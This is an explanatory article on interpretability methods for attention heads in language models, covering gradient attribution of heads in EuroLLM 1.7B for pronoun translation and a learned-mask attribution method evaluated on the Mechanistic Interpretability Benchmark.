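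The method can find promising heads from thousands of examples, but one example's gradient is a poor guide to how a large change in attention would affect that translation. For three heads, the researchers recomputed the gradient while setting the attention to values from 0.01 to 0.99. Averaged over the dataset, the gradient changed steadily in one direction. In individual examples it went up and down and even changed sign, so a cue that seems helpful at its current weight may become harmful when the weight rises.

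### Possible help and present use

Maka and colleagues distinguish three senses in which a head can have a function. The head may attend to the cue, as measured by its average weight. The model may rely on that attention, so that lowering the weight to 0.01 reduces accuracy. Or more attention may help, so that raising the weight to 0.99 improves accuracy.

The gradient estimates only whether more attention would help. The loss and its gradient are both 0 whenever the model already prefers the correct word. EuroLLM 1.7B chose the correct pronoun in 84.8% of the ContraPro examples. These examples did not affect the ranking of heads, so a head could be responsible for all those correct answers and still rank last.

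Some heads attended strongly to a relation, but changing that attention didn't measurably reduce or improve accuracy. In layer 14 of EuroLLM 1.7B, head 9 attends from the German pronoun the model is about to produce to the English one. Setting this attention anywhere between 0.01 and 0.99 produced no statistically significant change in accuracy. Maka and colleagues suspect redundancy, since other heads attend to the same words. But they changed one head at a time, so their results can't distinguish a redundant head from an irrelevant one. Lowering the attention in several of these heads together would distinguish the two.

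For gender, many of the same heads attended to the same relations in German, French, Polish and Russian, but the languages shared far fewer of the heads that improved accuracy. A shared attention pattern is therefore weak evidence that strengthening it will help in another language.

Training attention heads to attend more to their cues can make a model more accurate. Maka and colleagues did this by adjusting the query and key matrices of selected heads in EuroLLM 1.7B, which had scored 83.14% on ContraPro with one sentence of context. In four tests, training raised accuracy by 1.00 to 2.72 percentage points, while forcing the attention raised it by 2.64 to 3.58 points. General translation quality hardly changed after training.

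More attention to a name can also make the model less likely to produce it. On sentences such as "Then, Bob and Alice went to the house. Bob gave a drink to", EuroLLM 1.7B almost always prefers "Alice", by an average of 5.26 in the logits. Making a head in layer 20 attend to "Bob" at the end of the sentence widened this gap by more than 57%, the most of any change. That head apparently lowers the logit of the name it attends to. A heat map of its attention would highlight "Bob", even though the head was increasing the model's preference for the correct answer, "Alice".

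### Learned masks

A gradient estimates each component's effect while all the others keep their current values. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, instead train a mask to find which components work well together. Every component H gets a score s_H and a mask value α_H between 0 and 1. The model then runs with a mixture of the component's own output and its output on a counterfactual prompt:

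α_H · (own output) + (1 − α_H) · (output on the counterfactual prompt)

At each training step, the method picks a random number k and sets the mask values α_H = σ(s_H + c), where σ is the sigmoid function, which keeps each value between 0 and 1, and the constant c is chosen so that the values add up to k. It then adjusts the scores s_H to make the model more likely to give the correct answer. Because k varies during training, one set of scores ranks the components for circuits of every size.

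The method starts as a gradient attribution. All the scores begin at 0, so every component has the same mask value, and changing k moves all the components' activations together along a straight line between their counterfactual and actual values. Arora and colleagues prove that the expected scores after one step of plain gradient descent equal a form of integrated gradients. Further training accounts for interactions between components, because it evaluates each one alongside components with higher current scores.

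This method outperformed gradient times input, integrated gradients, AttnLRP, GIM, direct interventions and two older kinds of learned mask on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark's CPR measure, which gives higher scores to circuits that favour the correct answer. On the benchmark's private test set, it averaged 5.6, against 1.95 for the next-best entry.

The full model's level is 1, so the learned circuits greatly exaggerated its preference for the correct answer. The mask is trained on the same logit difference that CPR measures, which gives it an advantage over methods that do not optimise that difference. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that scores far above 1 at some circuit sizes can hide poor scores at others, and that large circuits dominate the average. They note that even a random ranking gets about 0.25 as the circuit grows from half the components to all of them.

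They therefore added a measure called compactness, which records how often a circuit still ranks the correct answer above the counterfactual one and gives small circuits more weight. On this measure, the learned mask was either ahead of integrated gradients or close behind, depending on the kind of component. Training the mask more often on small circuits put it ahead but lowered its CPR. The mask's large lead on CPR therefore shrinks when circuits must be small and still give the right answer.

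Gradients did better on attention heads than their overall scores suggest. When Arora and colleagues compared rankings of heads and feed-forward blocks, the weaker gradient methods' rankings clearly differed from the learned mask's for feed-forward blocks but not for heads. This agreement doesn't prove either ranking right, but it gives little reason to train a mask just to rank heads. These rankings are based on each head's whole output, so they don't show whether a head matters because of where it attends or because of what it copies.

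The learned rankings were also useful across some tasks. In Llama 3.1 8B, head 13 of layer 15 and head 21 of layer 16 ranked highly for subtraction, addition and calculations with months. The rankings from one of these tasks also produced good circuits for the others. This is better evidence that the heads have a general role in arithmetic than a high rank on any single task.
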